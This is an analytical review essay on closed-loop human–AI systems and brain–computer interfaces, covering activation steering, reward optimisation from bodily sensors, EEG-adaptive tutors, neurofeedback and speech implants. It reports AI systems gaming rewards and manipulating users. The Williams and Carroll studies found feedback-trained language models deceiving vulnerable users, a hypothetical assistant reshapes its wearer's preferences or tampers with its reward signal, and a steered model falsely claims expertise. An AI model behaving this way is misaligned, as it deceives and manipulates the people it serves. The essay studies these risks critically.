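In one run, Hu-Bolz and Stovold set the machine's weight on the user to 0.1, the weight of the user's own present state to −2, and the machine's influence on itself to 5. The user's entropy stayed high while the machine's fell, mutual information peaked early and then dropped, and transfer entropy ran almost entirely from the user to the machine. From this run they conclude that the machine behaved parasitically, using information from the user to reduce its own entropy.

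The one-way flow was built into the model. By itself, a weight of 0.1 can raise the user's chance of good knowledge only from 50 to 52.5 per cent, so the machine could hardly have had a measurable effect. The machine's entropy would also fall without a user to exploit. If every other weight in the machine's equation were zero, a machine in the strong state would stay there with a probability of σ(5), or 99.3 per cent, and a machine in the weak state would leave it half the time. The machine would end up in the strong state about 99 per cent of the time, with an entropy of about 0.1 bits.

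The run labelled parasitic also doesn't match the story that motivated the model. In the story, relying too much on the machine harms the person, but in this run the machine barely affects the person. The equations have no term for how much harder it becomes to manage without the machine, and they give a payoff to the user but not to the machine. A better test would compare how often users are well informed with the machine, without it, and after losing it. The model already tracks the user's knowledge, so this would mainly require adding the missing term.

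Hu-Bolz and Stovold say the main drawback of their model is that they haven't calibrated it on real data. They plan to get the user's transition probabilities from user studies. So far, they have shown that one set of weights can produce the pattern they call parasitic, but not whether the pattern holds for ChatGPT's users.

### A language model in place of a brain

In *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers at the MIT Media Lab describe something closer to an implant, a hypothetical "AI-Symbiont" that would decode and stimulate a person's neural activity. Testing this on people is neither practical nor ethical at present, so they simulated it using a language model in place of the person. They justify this by arguing that brains and language models both produce behaviour from internal activity spread over many units, which researchers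 can decode and manipulate.

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for two contrasting kinds of text, such as factual and inventive answers, and subtract the inventive average from the factual one. The result, v, is the direction in which the activations shift as the answers become more factual. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a similar way to find the pattern behind a trait such as "evil". To steer the model, researchers change its activations from h to h + cv as it writes. The size of c sets the strength of the push, and its sign determines whether the push is toward factual or inventive answers.

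In the MIT simulation, a second module reads the model's activations, classifies what the task requires and then steers the model. The researchers call steering that supports the task "augmentation" and steering that works against it "amputation". According to *What If AI Lived Inside Your Mind?* (2026), a machine-generated commentary on the published paper, the model was LLaMA-3.2, and steering it towards facts during a creative task counted as amputation. The factual mode's opposite was a "hallucinatory" mode, which combined creativity, embellishment and departure from the facts.

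A companion commentary, *Deconstruct* (2026), quotes one of the tasks at length. The language model had to play a high school teacher who explains quantum mechanics and is honest about the limits of their knowledge. Without steering, the teacher said, "I'm not going to pretend to be an expert." With supportive steering, the answer contained more such caveats. With opposing steering, the teacher chuckled nervously, winked, mentioned a doctorate in "a completely unrelated field" and claimed to be "basically a quantum expert". The MIT researchers thought the nervousness suggested awareness of deception. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned from a great deal of fiction, in which liars often chuckle nervously.

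Overall, the MIT researchers found that opposing steering did more harm than supportive steering did good. They suggest that the risks of badly aligned brain stimulation may substantially exceed the benefits of well-aligned stimulation.

### Why harmful steering may have cost more

A ceiling effect could produce this asymmetry, because a model that already does a task almost perfectly can get much worse but only slightly better. Suppose the chance of a good answer is σ(z), where σ is the logistic function, and steering raises or lowers z by 1.5. A model that starts at z = 2.5 gives good answers 92 per cent of the time. The helpful push raises this to 98 per cent and the harmful one lowers it to 73, so the loss is more than three times the gain although the two pushes are the same size. If the model started at 50 per cent, the same pushes would raise or lower the rate by 32 points.

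The teacher example fits this explanation, since the unsteered answer already did what the instructions asked, but one example can't show that the other tasks were as easy. Researchers could test the explanation by choosing tasks on which the unsteered model succeeds about half the time, or by comparing changes in z instead of changes in percentages.

Steering a model in any direction may also damage its general performance. Suppose a push changes a task score by 10 points in the intended direction, but any push that strong also disrupts the model and lowers the score by 4. Helpful steering then raises the score by 6 points, while harmful steering lowers it by 14. There is some evidence of such damage. *Persona vectors*, a forum post about the Anthropic work, reports that steering a model to undo unwanted personality changes also made it less intelligent. *Steering at the Source* (2026) traces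 much of the loss of coherence under steering to where the push is applied. Steering only a few components that govern style kept control of the persona and greatly reduced the loss. Repeating the MIT simulation with a push of the same size in a random direction would show how much of the harm came from disruption alone.

The choice of a language model matters too. Developers train chatbots to behave as helpful assistants, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds that this training moves them towards one region of possible personas but ties them to it only loosely. Steering a model further towards that region might therefore change little, while steering it away might bring out a different character. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* describes models that became theatrical and mystical under strong steering, regardless of the prompt. The winking teacher may be a mild case of this. If so, the simulation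 shows a weakness of chatbots that brains may not share.

The asymmetry may still hold for people. A healthy brain may also be near a ceiling for many tasks, and pushing a well-tuned system in an arbitrary direction usually makes it worse. But the same reasoning suggests that the balance would be better for patients, who start further from the ceiling. Unlike the simulated brain, people can also notice that something is wrong, adapt to the stimulation, or ask for it to stop.

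If the asymmetry is real, the decoder must reach a minimum accuracy for stimulation to be worthwhile. Suppose stimulation produces a gain g when the decoder identifies the person's intention correctly and a loss L when it doesn't. If the decoder is correct with probability p, stimulation is worthwhile on average only if pg > (1 − p)L, which means that p must exceed L/(g + L). This threshold is 50 per cent when the loss equals the gain and 75 per cent when the loss is three times the gain.

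### Conditional mutualism under governance

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) models a whole society instead of a single user. Chakraborty thinks obedience is the wrong standard for AI systems that learn, since people's instructions are often incomplete or contradictory. Chakraborty instead proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI systems both benefit, and institutions keep the relationship reversible and open to challenge.

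Every person and every AI system in the model has a level of physical viability, p, psychological trust, ψ, and social legitimacy, s. Each AI system also has a level of developmental freedom, r. Two people and one AI system therefore need ten numbers. Each person and system also has a list of what it demands and what it supplies, such as information, energy, maintenance or data. The compatibility of person i with AI system j is

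mᵢⱼ = ½[cos(what i demands, what j supplies) + cos(what j demands, what i supplies)],

where the cosine is 1 if two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) The model multiplies this score by how much contact the two have.

The formula measures fairness poorly because a cosine doesn't depend on amounts. If an AI system gives a person one minute of exactly the help they want in return for a year of exactly the recordings it needs, the score is almost 1. If the system gets everything it needs and the person gets nothing, the score is still about 0.5. A model built on this score can't detect an unequal exchange, which is the main concern in the debate about exploitation.

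Chakraborty combines these ingredients into a single quantity,

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC,

where S stands for safety, U for mutual utility, R for reversibility, D for developmental freedom and C for conflict. The Greek letters are weights. Society is assumed to change in whatever direction raises J fastest:

ẋ = b − Ax − νx³.

Here x contains all the levels, b is support from outside, and the cubic term stops runaway growth. The matrix A adds together self-regulation (Q), governance (G) and the penalty on conflict (K), and subtracts mutual benefit (M). Chakraborty proves that there is exactly one equilibrium, which society reaches from any starting point, if

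smallest eigenvalue of (Q + γG + λK) > δ × largest eigenvalue of M.

The condition requires the restraints at their weakest to be stronger than mutual reinforcement at its strongest. More governance or a heavier penalty on conflict makes it easier to satisfy. More mutual benefit makes it harder, because two partners who boost each other can set off runaway growth.

A system can become more stable in this sense while doing worse. In a version with one variable and no cubic term, the equilibrium is b divided by A. If b, self-regulation and mutual benefit are all 1, and governance and the conflict penalty are each 0.5, then A = 1 and the equilibrium is 1. Raising governance to 2.5 increases A to 3, which makes the system more stable but lowers the equilibrium from 1 to 1/3.

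The proof depends on two assumptions that matter in practice. First, it assumes that everyone's actions increase J. A company that raised its fee because its customers could no longer leave would lower J, but the equations include no such company. Second, the proof that J has a maximum requires every variable to eventually limit its own growth, but the model gives that limit only to AI development. This gap matters only when the stability condition fails, in which case one side might come to dominate.

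Chakraborty also simulated a reduced version with four averages: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. The coexistence index in the table is high when the first three are all high and conflict is low. The domination index measures the AI side's advantage over human viability and governance.

| Measure | Moderate governance | No governance | Excessive governance |
|---|---|---|---|
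| Coexistence index | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Domination index | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Conflict | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Recovery time after a shock | 23 | 41 | 68 |

In a separate test, Chakraborty varied the initial levels of AI development and governance over a grid of 1,225 combinations. Of these, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to AI domination and 7 per cent to a state with little benefit for anyone. The initial level of AI development mattered most. These percentages apply only to this grid and the chosen parameters, so they don't estimate how likely domination is in the real world. Chakraborty calls the simulations illustrative and says the variables would need practical definitions before anyone could measure them.

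The low score for excessive governance also needs careful interpretation, because the index counts AI development as a good in itself. A society in which people flourished with modest AI would therefore score badly. The model supports the limited conclusion that a relation can benefit both sides under some conditions and harm one of them under others, as biologists already knew from plants and their root fungi.

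### When a bodily signal becomes the reward

In Chakraborty's equations, society pursues a broad measure of everyone's good. A real closed loop is more likely to optimise something a sensor can measure. Suppose a wristband estimates its wearer's calm on a scale from 0 to 1, and an assistant learns to maximise the reading. The wearer is worried about an unpaid bill. Helping to pay it would give a reading of 0.6, because filling in the forms is tedious, while playing a funny video would give 0.8. The assistant therefore plays the video, and the bill stays unpaid. This can happen even when the sensor is perfectly accurate and the wearer really is calmer.

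A longer planning horizon looks like the obvious remedy. Once the bill is paid, calm might be 0.9 in every later round, whereas the assistant has to distract the wearer again each time the worry returns. But a long horizon also makes it worthwhile to change the wearer. Suppose the assistant could spend two rounds, with calm at only 0.5, teaching the wearer not to care about bills, after which calm would be 1.0 in every round. The total rewards are:

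| Strategy | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distract the wearer each time | **1.6** | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Help pay the bill | 1.5 | **4.2** | 8.7 |
| Teach the wearer not to care | 1.0 | 4.0 | **9.0** |

A short-sighted optimiser distracts the wearer, a moderately far-sighted one pays the bill, and a very far-sighted one changes the wearer. The exact horizons at which the best strategy changes come from invented numbers, but the problem doesn't depend on them. If a device could immediately produce a calm reading of 1.0 by stimulating the nervous system, doing so would beat all three strategies at every horizon. An optimiser that can write to its reward signal can maximise its reward without improving the wearer's life.

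More generally, an AI system can influence the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in software that recommends content, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They argued that a recommender trained for long-term engagement has an incentive to make its users' preferences easier to satisfy. They proposed predicting how a new recommender would change users' preferences and penalising it for shifting them outside a range that the designers considered safe. In simulations, this avoided manipulative behaviour while still keeping users engaged.

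Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to AI alignment in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most alignment methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. In their framework, the function that scores the AI system's actions changes over time, partly because the actions can influence it. This makes it hard to decide which version of the person should do the scoring. The wearer who has learned not to care about bills may sincerely approve of the result, though the earlier wearer would have objected. Always using the earlier person's preferences would avoid this problem, but it would also count against a teacher who gave someone a new interest. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible standards and found that each either permitted influence people might not want or made the system too cautious.

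In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users where this earned better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, which an average over all users would hardly reveal. Additional safety training and automatic filters helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

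The researchers built the vulnerable users, so the study doesn't show how many real people would respond the same way. It does show that an optimiser can find such users without instructions to look for them. A bodily sensor could make the search easier, since it picks up reactions that a person wouldn't report or even notice. It may not make the system more honest, even though a pulse is harder to fake than a thumbs-up, because the trouble in these studies comes from users whose response to manipulation is sincere and would show up in their bodies too.

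A person can use a thumbs-down to object to what the system is trying to do, but a calm reading doesn't show whether the person approves of it. Designers could limit the damage by letting the signal choose only among actions that the person has already accepted. For example, an assistant that had to help with the bill could use the wristband to find the least stressful way of filling in the forms. The 0.8 for the funny video would not matter, because the video would not be among the options.

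## Laboratory experiments without surgery

Experiments on volunteers can test assumptions built into the simulations, such as whether a bodily signal is reliable enough to steer a machine and whether the person benefits when it does. Researchers can run them without surgery by recording brain activity from the scalp or in a scanner, and by influencing it through words, pictures and rewards. The participants are usually few and healthy, so most of these studies show that something is possible but not how well it would work for the average user.

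### A cursor steered by reactions

Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016), in *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, had 19 people watch a cursor jump around a 4 × 4 grid of points, with the target marked in one corner. After each jump, the participants pressed one key if the move was acceptable for reaching the target and another if it wasn't. The computer logged the key presses but used EEG from 64 scalp electrodes to steer the cursor.

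For the first 600 jumps the cursor moved at random. The software learned to distinguish each person's response to a jump straight towards the target from their response to a jump at least 135 degrees off course. The two responses already differed about 180 thousandths of a second after the jump. For 16 of the participants, the computer then closed the loop:

1. The cursor jumped in one of up to eight directions.
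2. The software classified the brain's response as "correct" or "incorrect".
3. The computer made directions classified as correct more likely and the others less likely.
4. The cursor jumped again, using the new probabilities.

Zander and colleagues compared this with a cursor that moved at random and with a simulated cursor that received perfect feedback. The table gives the median number of jumps to the target.

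| Grid | Random | Steered by EEG | Perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

The brain signals closed 82 per cent of the gap between random and perfect performance on the small grid and 88 per cent on the large one, which the software had not seen in training. On the small grid, 88 runs hit the target and seven reached the limit of 55 jumps without hitting it.

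The participants had consented to the experiment and knew that the equipment was recording their brain activity, but they didn't know that they were influencing the cursor. They were judging every jump deliberately, as instructed, so the computer was detecting conscious judgements, which is less mysterious than detecting unconscious ones.

Zander and colleagues' better argument for such systems is that the person doesn't have to compose a command. They also argue that such systems widen the bottleneck between people and computers, but this one was slow. Each jump took three seconds, so in a typical run on the small grid the computer took 39 seconds to identify which of four corners the person had in mind. That is 2 bits, or about 0.05 bits a second, and a single key press would have conveyed it at once. The response did grow steadily with the angle of the error, so a later system could extract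 more from each jump than a yes or no.

### Error responses as a teaching signal

The cursor learned by reinforcement, with a brain response as the reward. Other researchers have done the same with the error-related potential, a change in the EEG that appears a fraction of a second after someone notices a mistake. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (2015), Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues asked 12 people to watch a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one, and to judge whether each movement brought the device closer to its target. The devices used the participants' error-related potentials to learn to reach the targets. In this study, the participants knew they were assessing the device, and each device could move to only a few positions.

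A device can learn from a signal that is often wrong by trying things repeatedly. If the decoder judges a movement correctly 75 per cent of the time, a device that tries the same movement five times and accepts the majority verdict will be right about 90 per cent of the time, provided the mistakes are independent. Somebody who has misunderstood the task will produce the same misleading response on every attempt, so repetition won't correct the error. Repetition is also unsuitable when the action does damage, as when a robot learning to carry glasses drops one.

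DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2018) therefore combined the error response with deliberate hand gestures in *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals for Real-Time Gesture and Error Detection*. Seven people with no training on the system watched a robot choose between drilling targets. If their EEG indicated a mistake, the robot stopped, and they corrected it with a gesture that sensors on the forearm detected. The robot's rate of correct choices rose from about 70 to more than 97 per cent. Much of that improvement came from the gestures, whereas the KAIST simulations relied on the brain signal alone.

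### New people, other tasks and ordinary days

The robot study used a decoder on people who hadn't supplied its training data. Researchers more often calibrate a decoder for each user, because the brain patterns that accompany a mental state differ between people and even between sessions with the same person. *Tracing Pilots’ Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* gives the typical accuracy of a calibrated decoder as 65 to 95 per cent for a single response.

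Even an accuracy in the middle of that range can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a student is frustrated 10 per cent of the time, and a decoder correctly identifies both frustration and its absence 80 per cent of the time. In 100 checks, it will catch 8 of the 10 frustrated moments and raise a false alarm at 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of its 26 alarms, or 31 per cent, will be correct. A tutoring program that offered a hint at each alarm would interrupt a student who wasn't frustrated more than twice as often as it helped one who was.

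Decoders also have to work on tasks they weren't trained on. Many workload studies use functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the skull to measure oxygen in the brain's blood. According to *Visualization and workload with implicit fNIRS-based BCI*, most of these studies train the decoder on the N-back task, in which people say whether an item matches the one they saw N steps earlier, and then use the decoder to adjust the difficulty of a different task. The N-back task is convenient because experimenters can make it harder by raising N. But a decoder trained to distinguish remembering one letter from remembering three may not detect the strain of a difficult conversation.

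Emotion and workload can also be confused with each other. In a doctoral dissertation, Grissmann found that brain measures of memory load also changed with how pleasant the situation was, and that measures of pleasantness failed to register changes in it when memory load was high. Software could still classify both states well enough for use in an experimental tutor, and a simple learning game gave similar results. But the tutor might mistake an upset student for an overworked one, and it might fail to detect that a student is upset when the work is demanding.

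Inferring how someone feels is harder still in daily life. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data in a Large Student Sample* (Siepe, Fried and colleagues, 2025) followed nearly 800 students, who wore a commercial smartwatch and reported how they felt four times a day for about three months. For most of them, the watch's stress score had almost no relation to the stress they reported, although its sleep measurements did much better. The watch derives its stress score from the heartbeat, which also changes for reasons other than worry. The watch may have measured the body's arousal correctly while the students reported something else, but in that case a loop that lowers the watch's score isn't necessarily relieving anyone's stress.

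This result doesn't apply directly to EEG, which has other problems outside the laboratory. Blinking, talking and clenching the jaw produce electrical signals that can swamp those of the brain. Researchers have begun to try brain decoders in conversation, even though it combines several of these difficulties. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) examines workload and agreement, two states that a chatbot could use.

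Some researchers hope that a very large model trained on thousands of people will work on a new person without calibration. NeuroLM, for example, learned from more than 25,000 hours of EEG. But most of those recordings come from hospital patients, and Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) caution in *NeuroChat* that such models may do worse on healthy people.

### Choosing sentences to change brain activity

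A two-way channel has to influence brain activity as well as read it. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, tested using ordinary written sentences to influence it. They targeted the language network, a set of regions on the left side of the brain that respond much more to language than to other things.

Five people first read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner that tracked blood oxygen in the brain (functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI). The researchers gave the same sentences to GPT2-XL, an early language model, and recorded its activations at the end of each one. They then fitted a formula that predicts the brain's response from these activations. If xᵢ is the list of activations for sentence i, and yᵢ is the average response of the five brains, the method looks for the weights w that minimise

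Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises large weights to keep the formula from fitting chance patterns in the data. Once they had the weights, the researchers could predict the response to any sentence without scanning anyone.

They searched about 1.8 million sentences and picked 250 that should produce the strongest response and 250 that should produce the weakest. Three new people then read these in the scanner, mixed in with the original 1,000. Compared with the original sentences, the response was 85.7 per cent higher for the "drive" sentences and 97.5 per cent lower for the "suppress" sentences. Four more people read many of the same sentences grouped by type, and the differences shrank to 12.9 per cent higher and 56.6 per cent lower. The effect went in the same direction each time, but its size depends on how the experimenters present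 and analyse the sentences.

The formula was much better at picking extremes than at predicting the response to an individual ordinary sentence. Across all 1,500 sentences, its predictions correlated at 0.43 with the new readers' responses. A perfect model could reach about 0.62, given the noise and the differences between people. For the 1,000 ordinary sentences alone, the correlation was 0.30, so the formula accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation.

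The examples make the effect seem less sinister than the word "control" might suggest. "Turin loves me not, nor will." increases activity in the network, and "We were sitting on the couch." reduces it. Surprising, ungrammatical or implausible sentences tended to produce stronger responses, presumably because they take more work to understand. The novelty is that a machine found sentences that worked on the brains of people it had no data about, and those people only had to read them.

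Tuckute and colleagues say they closed the loop by scanning new people, but the computer had chosen every sentence in advance and didn't adjust to each reader's brain responses. In an exploratory test with two people, they also let the model rewrite sentences instead of searching for them. Sentences rewritten to excite the language network raised its activity 57 per cent above the ordinary level, but those rewritten to suppress it failed to do so, probably because many had turned into lists of words. Neither experiment measured whether the readers understood more, believed anything different or felt any better, and a more active language network isn't a benefit in itself.

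### Rewarding a brain pattern the person can't identify

Decoded neurofeedback changes the brain more selectively. Software rewards a person whenever their brain activity resembles a chosen pattern, and the person never learns what the pattern stands for. The first demonstration was *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, by Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011). Ten people looked at striped patches in a scanner, and software identified which activity in their early visual areas went with each of three orientations. On later days, the participants tried to make a disc on the screen grow, using any mental strategy they liked, and earned more money for a larger disc. The disc grew when their brain activity resembled the pattern for one chosen orientation.

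After several days of training, the participants had become better at recognising that orientation but not the other two. They hadn't discovered what the disc measured, and when asked to guess the orientation, they did no better than chance. They knew they were training their brains, and they worked at it for money, so this isn't a way of changing an unwilling person. But they had agreed to the training without knowing its target state.

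Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016) applied the method to fear in *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity that bypasses conscious exposure*. They paired two coloured patterns with mild electric shocks until both patterns made the 17 volunteers sweat. Over three days, they then paid the volunteers whenever brain activity linked to one of the colours appeared. Afterwards, that colour produced a smaller sweat response than the other. Because each volunteer had an untreated fear for comparison, the general fading of fear over time can't explain the result.

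An unconscious treatment for phobias is appealing because the usual one, gradual exposure to the feared thing, is so unpleasant that many people refuse it or drop out. In *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018) worked with people who were afraid of at least two animals. They inferred the brain pattern for each animal from other people's scans, so the participants didn't have to look at many pictures of what frightened them. Neither the participants nor the experimenters who dealt with them knew which animal was the target. Sweating and activity in the amygdala, a region involved in responding to threats, fell for the target animal, but the participants' ratings of their fear did not clearly change.

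*A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (Cushing, Lau and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 23 people with at least two diagnosed animal phobias to one, three or five sessions, and analysed the main outcome for 18 of them. The amygdala's response fell for the treated animal but not for the other one. This supports the earlier results, this time in people with a diagnosis, but the groups were very small and the main outcome was again a brain signal. Several researchers also took part in more than one of the fear studies, so these aren't independent replications.

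A therapist would want to know whether someone with a spider phobia can now go down to the cellar. A smaller amygdala response may help with that, or the person's palms may sweat less while the fear stays the same. The effect is also hard to interpret, because the rewarded pattern may include activity that the decoder's designers weren't looking for, and the participants' own strategies may contribute.

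The secrecy can be acceptable when a patient asks for help with a fear of spiders, because they can agree to the target state beforehand and are spared distress by not noticing the pattern during training. If an operator used the same procedure to make a brand seem more attractive, and described it only as "attention training", participants would have agreed to the scanner and the disc but not to the change in themselves. For now, the many hours required in a large scanner are a considerable protection against such misuse.

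### A chatbot that adapts to engagement

NeuroChat, an experimental tutor from the MIT Media Lab, joins a language model to live EEG in a full loop. It uses the same ratio as NASA's loop of the 1990s, beta/(alpha + theta), measured with a four-channel consumer headband. The student first relaxes for two minutes and then spends two minutes on a word game, in which each word has to begin with the last letter of the one before. These give the student's lowest and highest values of the index, and the program rescales later readings to

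E_norm = (E − E_min)/(E_max − E_min).

If the index ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 during calibration, for example, a reading of 1.0 becomes 0.75. The program averages the score over 15 seconds while the student reads an answer. When the student starts typing the next question, the program freezes the score and adds it to the question without showing the student. The language model, GPT-4-turbo, then adjusts the depth, format and tone of its reply.

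The model has no fixed rule for responding to a score of 0.3 or 0.7. Baradari and colleagues tried such rules in pilot tests but found that students differed too much in what helped them. When they asked the model to optimise for engagement, it became overly casual and upbeat. It did better when they described the score as a sign of mental load.

The researchers recruited 30 people for the main experiment, mostly from universities. Each spent 20 minutes with NeuroChat and 20 with an ordinary GPT tutor, learning about *Tyrannosaurus rex* in one session and the Taiping Rebellion in the other. The researchers varied the order of topics and tutors. They didn't tell participants that one of the chatbots was adapting to their brain activity, or that a quiz and an essay would follow. The analysis covers 24 people, although the paper lists seven exclusions, which would leave 23. Six of the seven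 were excluded for missing or poor EEG data, which is a high failure rate for people sitting still at a desk.

Measured engagement was 0.186 standard deviations higher with NeuroChat, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). In interviews, many participants said they had changed their approach in the second session because they now expected a quiz. When the researchers added session order to the analysis, the difference rose to 0.216 and was statistically significant (p = 0.029). The adjustment is reasonable, but they made it after hearing the interviews, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.022 to 0.410, or from almost no effect to a moderate one.

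NeuroChat didn't significantly improve learning. The average quiz score was 61.02 per cent with NeuroChat and 60.66 per cent with the ordinary tutor, and the essay scores were 18.27 and 17.69 points. The study didn't measure wellbeing. In the interviews, 14 of the 24 participants described NeuroChat as more lifelike, creative or engaging, while eight said the ordinary tutor's plainer style was closer to how they liked to learn. One participant found NeuroChat's conversation more stressful because they were continually expected to answer.

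The comparison also can't show that the brain signal made the difference. NeuroChat had instructions to use analogies, examples and Socratic questions, and the ordinary tutor had different instructions. A livelier teaching style might have raised engagement even with the headband switched off. To test this, a third group could use a tutor with NeuroChat's instructions but with random scores, or scores recorded from somebody else. If those students were just as engaged, the headband would be unnecessary.

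Baradari and colleagues acknowledge that the index can also rise with confusion, frustration or overload, and that NeuroChat doesn't distinguish these from productive effort. They suggest 20 minutes may be too short for engagement to turn into learning, which is plausible but untested. An earlier system they cite, Pay Attention!, did improve students' recall of a story. Its animated or robotic storyteller raised its voice and gestured when the listener's EEG showed flagging attention. But the storyteller had a fixed lesson to teach, whereas NeuroChat's users chose what to ask about. In *NeuroChat Public Release Waitlist*, MIT Media Lab now invites people to sign up for a public version and says the tutor can enhance engagement.

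Other systems connect language models to live physiological signals for narrower purposes. AdaptiveCoPilot, which Baradari and colleagues describe, uses fNIRS to estimate a pilot's mental load in a virtual cockpit and adjusts the visual, spoken and written cues accordingly. The designers can at least check whether the pilot flies better, so they don't have to rely on the signal alone.

### Cognitive probing and consent

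In Zander's experiment, each cursor movement also tested the person's reaction. Researchers call this cognitive probing. A system presents something to learn from the brain's response, then uses that response to choose what to present next. Zander and colleagues compare the probe to a command from the machine to the user's brain, which the brain answers automatically. Their own method of choosing probes was fairly crude, but they imagine a system that looks for gaps in its model of the user and picks probes to fill them.

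A few weak answers can combine into strong evidence. Suppose an employer uses software to find out whether a worker is thinking of leaving. The software occasionally places a story about changing jobs in the worker's news feed, and a headband classifies each reaction as "interested" or "not interested", with 70 per cent accuracy. If the software starts from even odds, and "interested" readings come to outnumber the others by five, the odds that the worker is thinking of leaving are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. This again assumes independent errors, and a worker might be interested in job stories for other reasons. But the software could vary the stories to rule those reasons out, without the worker seeing anything except news.

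Someone who agrees to wear a headband at work probably expects it to record their reactions to their work, and that agreement doesn't obviously cover questions the software makes up later. A person who is asked a question aloud can refuse to answer, lie or ask why the other party wants to know. A probe removes these options, because the response comes before the person has decided anything, and they may not realise they were asked anything. Even where the law limits emotion inference at work, a worker can't object to a probe they don't know about.

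People constantly probe each other, but brain responses are much harder to control than facial expressions or clicks. When a teacher mentions an exam to see whether the class looks worried, a student can see the teacher looking and keep a straight face. Websites have long shown different headlines to different visitors to find out which gets more clicks, and a visitor can decide not to click.

Zander and colleagues warn that automatic responses are a potential danger to informed consent, and they want users to have full access to information about a system's goals and actions. But announcing a probe may change the reaction to it. One solution would be for the person to approve the subjects of the probes in advance, and to see a log of them afterwards, with what the system inferred from each. This would suit another of their ideas, an electronic book that changes its plot according to the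 reader's feelings. They note that the reader wouldn't need to know that the system existed. A reader who had agreed to an adaptive thriller would lose little by not noticing each test, but someone who thought they were buying an ordinary thriller would be tested without their consent.

Probing can also be done openly. *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* (2024) presents EEGChat, a proof of concept that uses what the paper calls indirect cognitive probing to help a person take part in a conversation. Software transcribes the other speaker's question and offers keywords for a reply. The user selects a keyword through the EEG by concentrating on it, and a language model turns it into an answer. The model therefore supplies most of the words, and it needed tuning to answer more reliably from the user's viewpoint and add fewer false details. But the user can see the question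 and the keywords, and knows that concentrating on a keyword will select it.

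## Clinical trials of implants that read, stimulate or do both

EEGChat's user only picks keywords, but some people with electrodes inside the skull now produce whole sentences of their own. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* found just 80 people in 112 studies of implants for severe paralysis or loss of speech, and only 17.9 per cent of the studies measured clinical outcomes. That count excludes stimulators for Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, which well over 100,000 people have. Most of these stimulators deliver current continuously without responding to brain activity.

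### Decoding attempted speech

A speech implant records activity in the part of the motor cortex that controls the mouth, tongue and larynx. Its software estimates from this activity which speech sounds the user is attempting, then searches for the most likely words with a language model. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man, referred to as T15, with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in his brain in 2023, and his carers later learned to start the system without researchers present.

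T15 used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced 183,060 sentences and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute with it. His earlier options were slower, at 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through people who had learned to interpret his speech.

Earlier decoders were slower or made many more mistakes. The first row of the table comes from the review *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*. T15's figures come from tests in which he repeated sentences shown on a screen. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words intended.

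| Decoder (one person each) | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes on the brain's surface, 2021 | 50 | 15.2 | 25.6% |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface, 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Electrodes in the cortex, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| T15, speaking with his voice | 125,000 | 30.6 | under 1% |
| T15, moving his mouth silently | 125,000 | 49.7 | 3.5% |

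T15's highest accuracy and highest speed were therefore not achieved together. In daily life he mostly spoke silently, because it took less effort. He rated 53.3 per cent of his everyday sentences as completely correct, corrected another 12.9 per cent himself and rated 26.1 per cent as mostly correct. He judged strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as a mistake. He also often ran several sentences together, and longer utterances are less likely to be completely correct. If each word has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, a 20-word utterance has an 82 per cent chance of containing no errors, and a 50-word one has a 61 per cent chance.

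Some mistakes are hard for a listener to spot because the language model tends to produce fluent sentences. One sentence that T15 rated "mostly correct" was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A listener might suspect that "killer whales" was wrong but couldn't know which words he had meant. T15 could see the text and correct it, which is an important safeguard when software fills gaps in somebody's speech.

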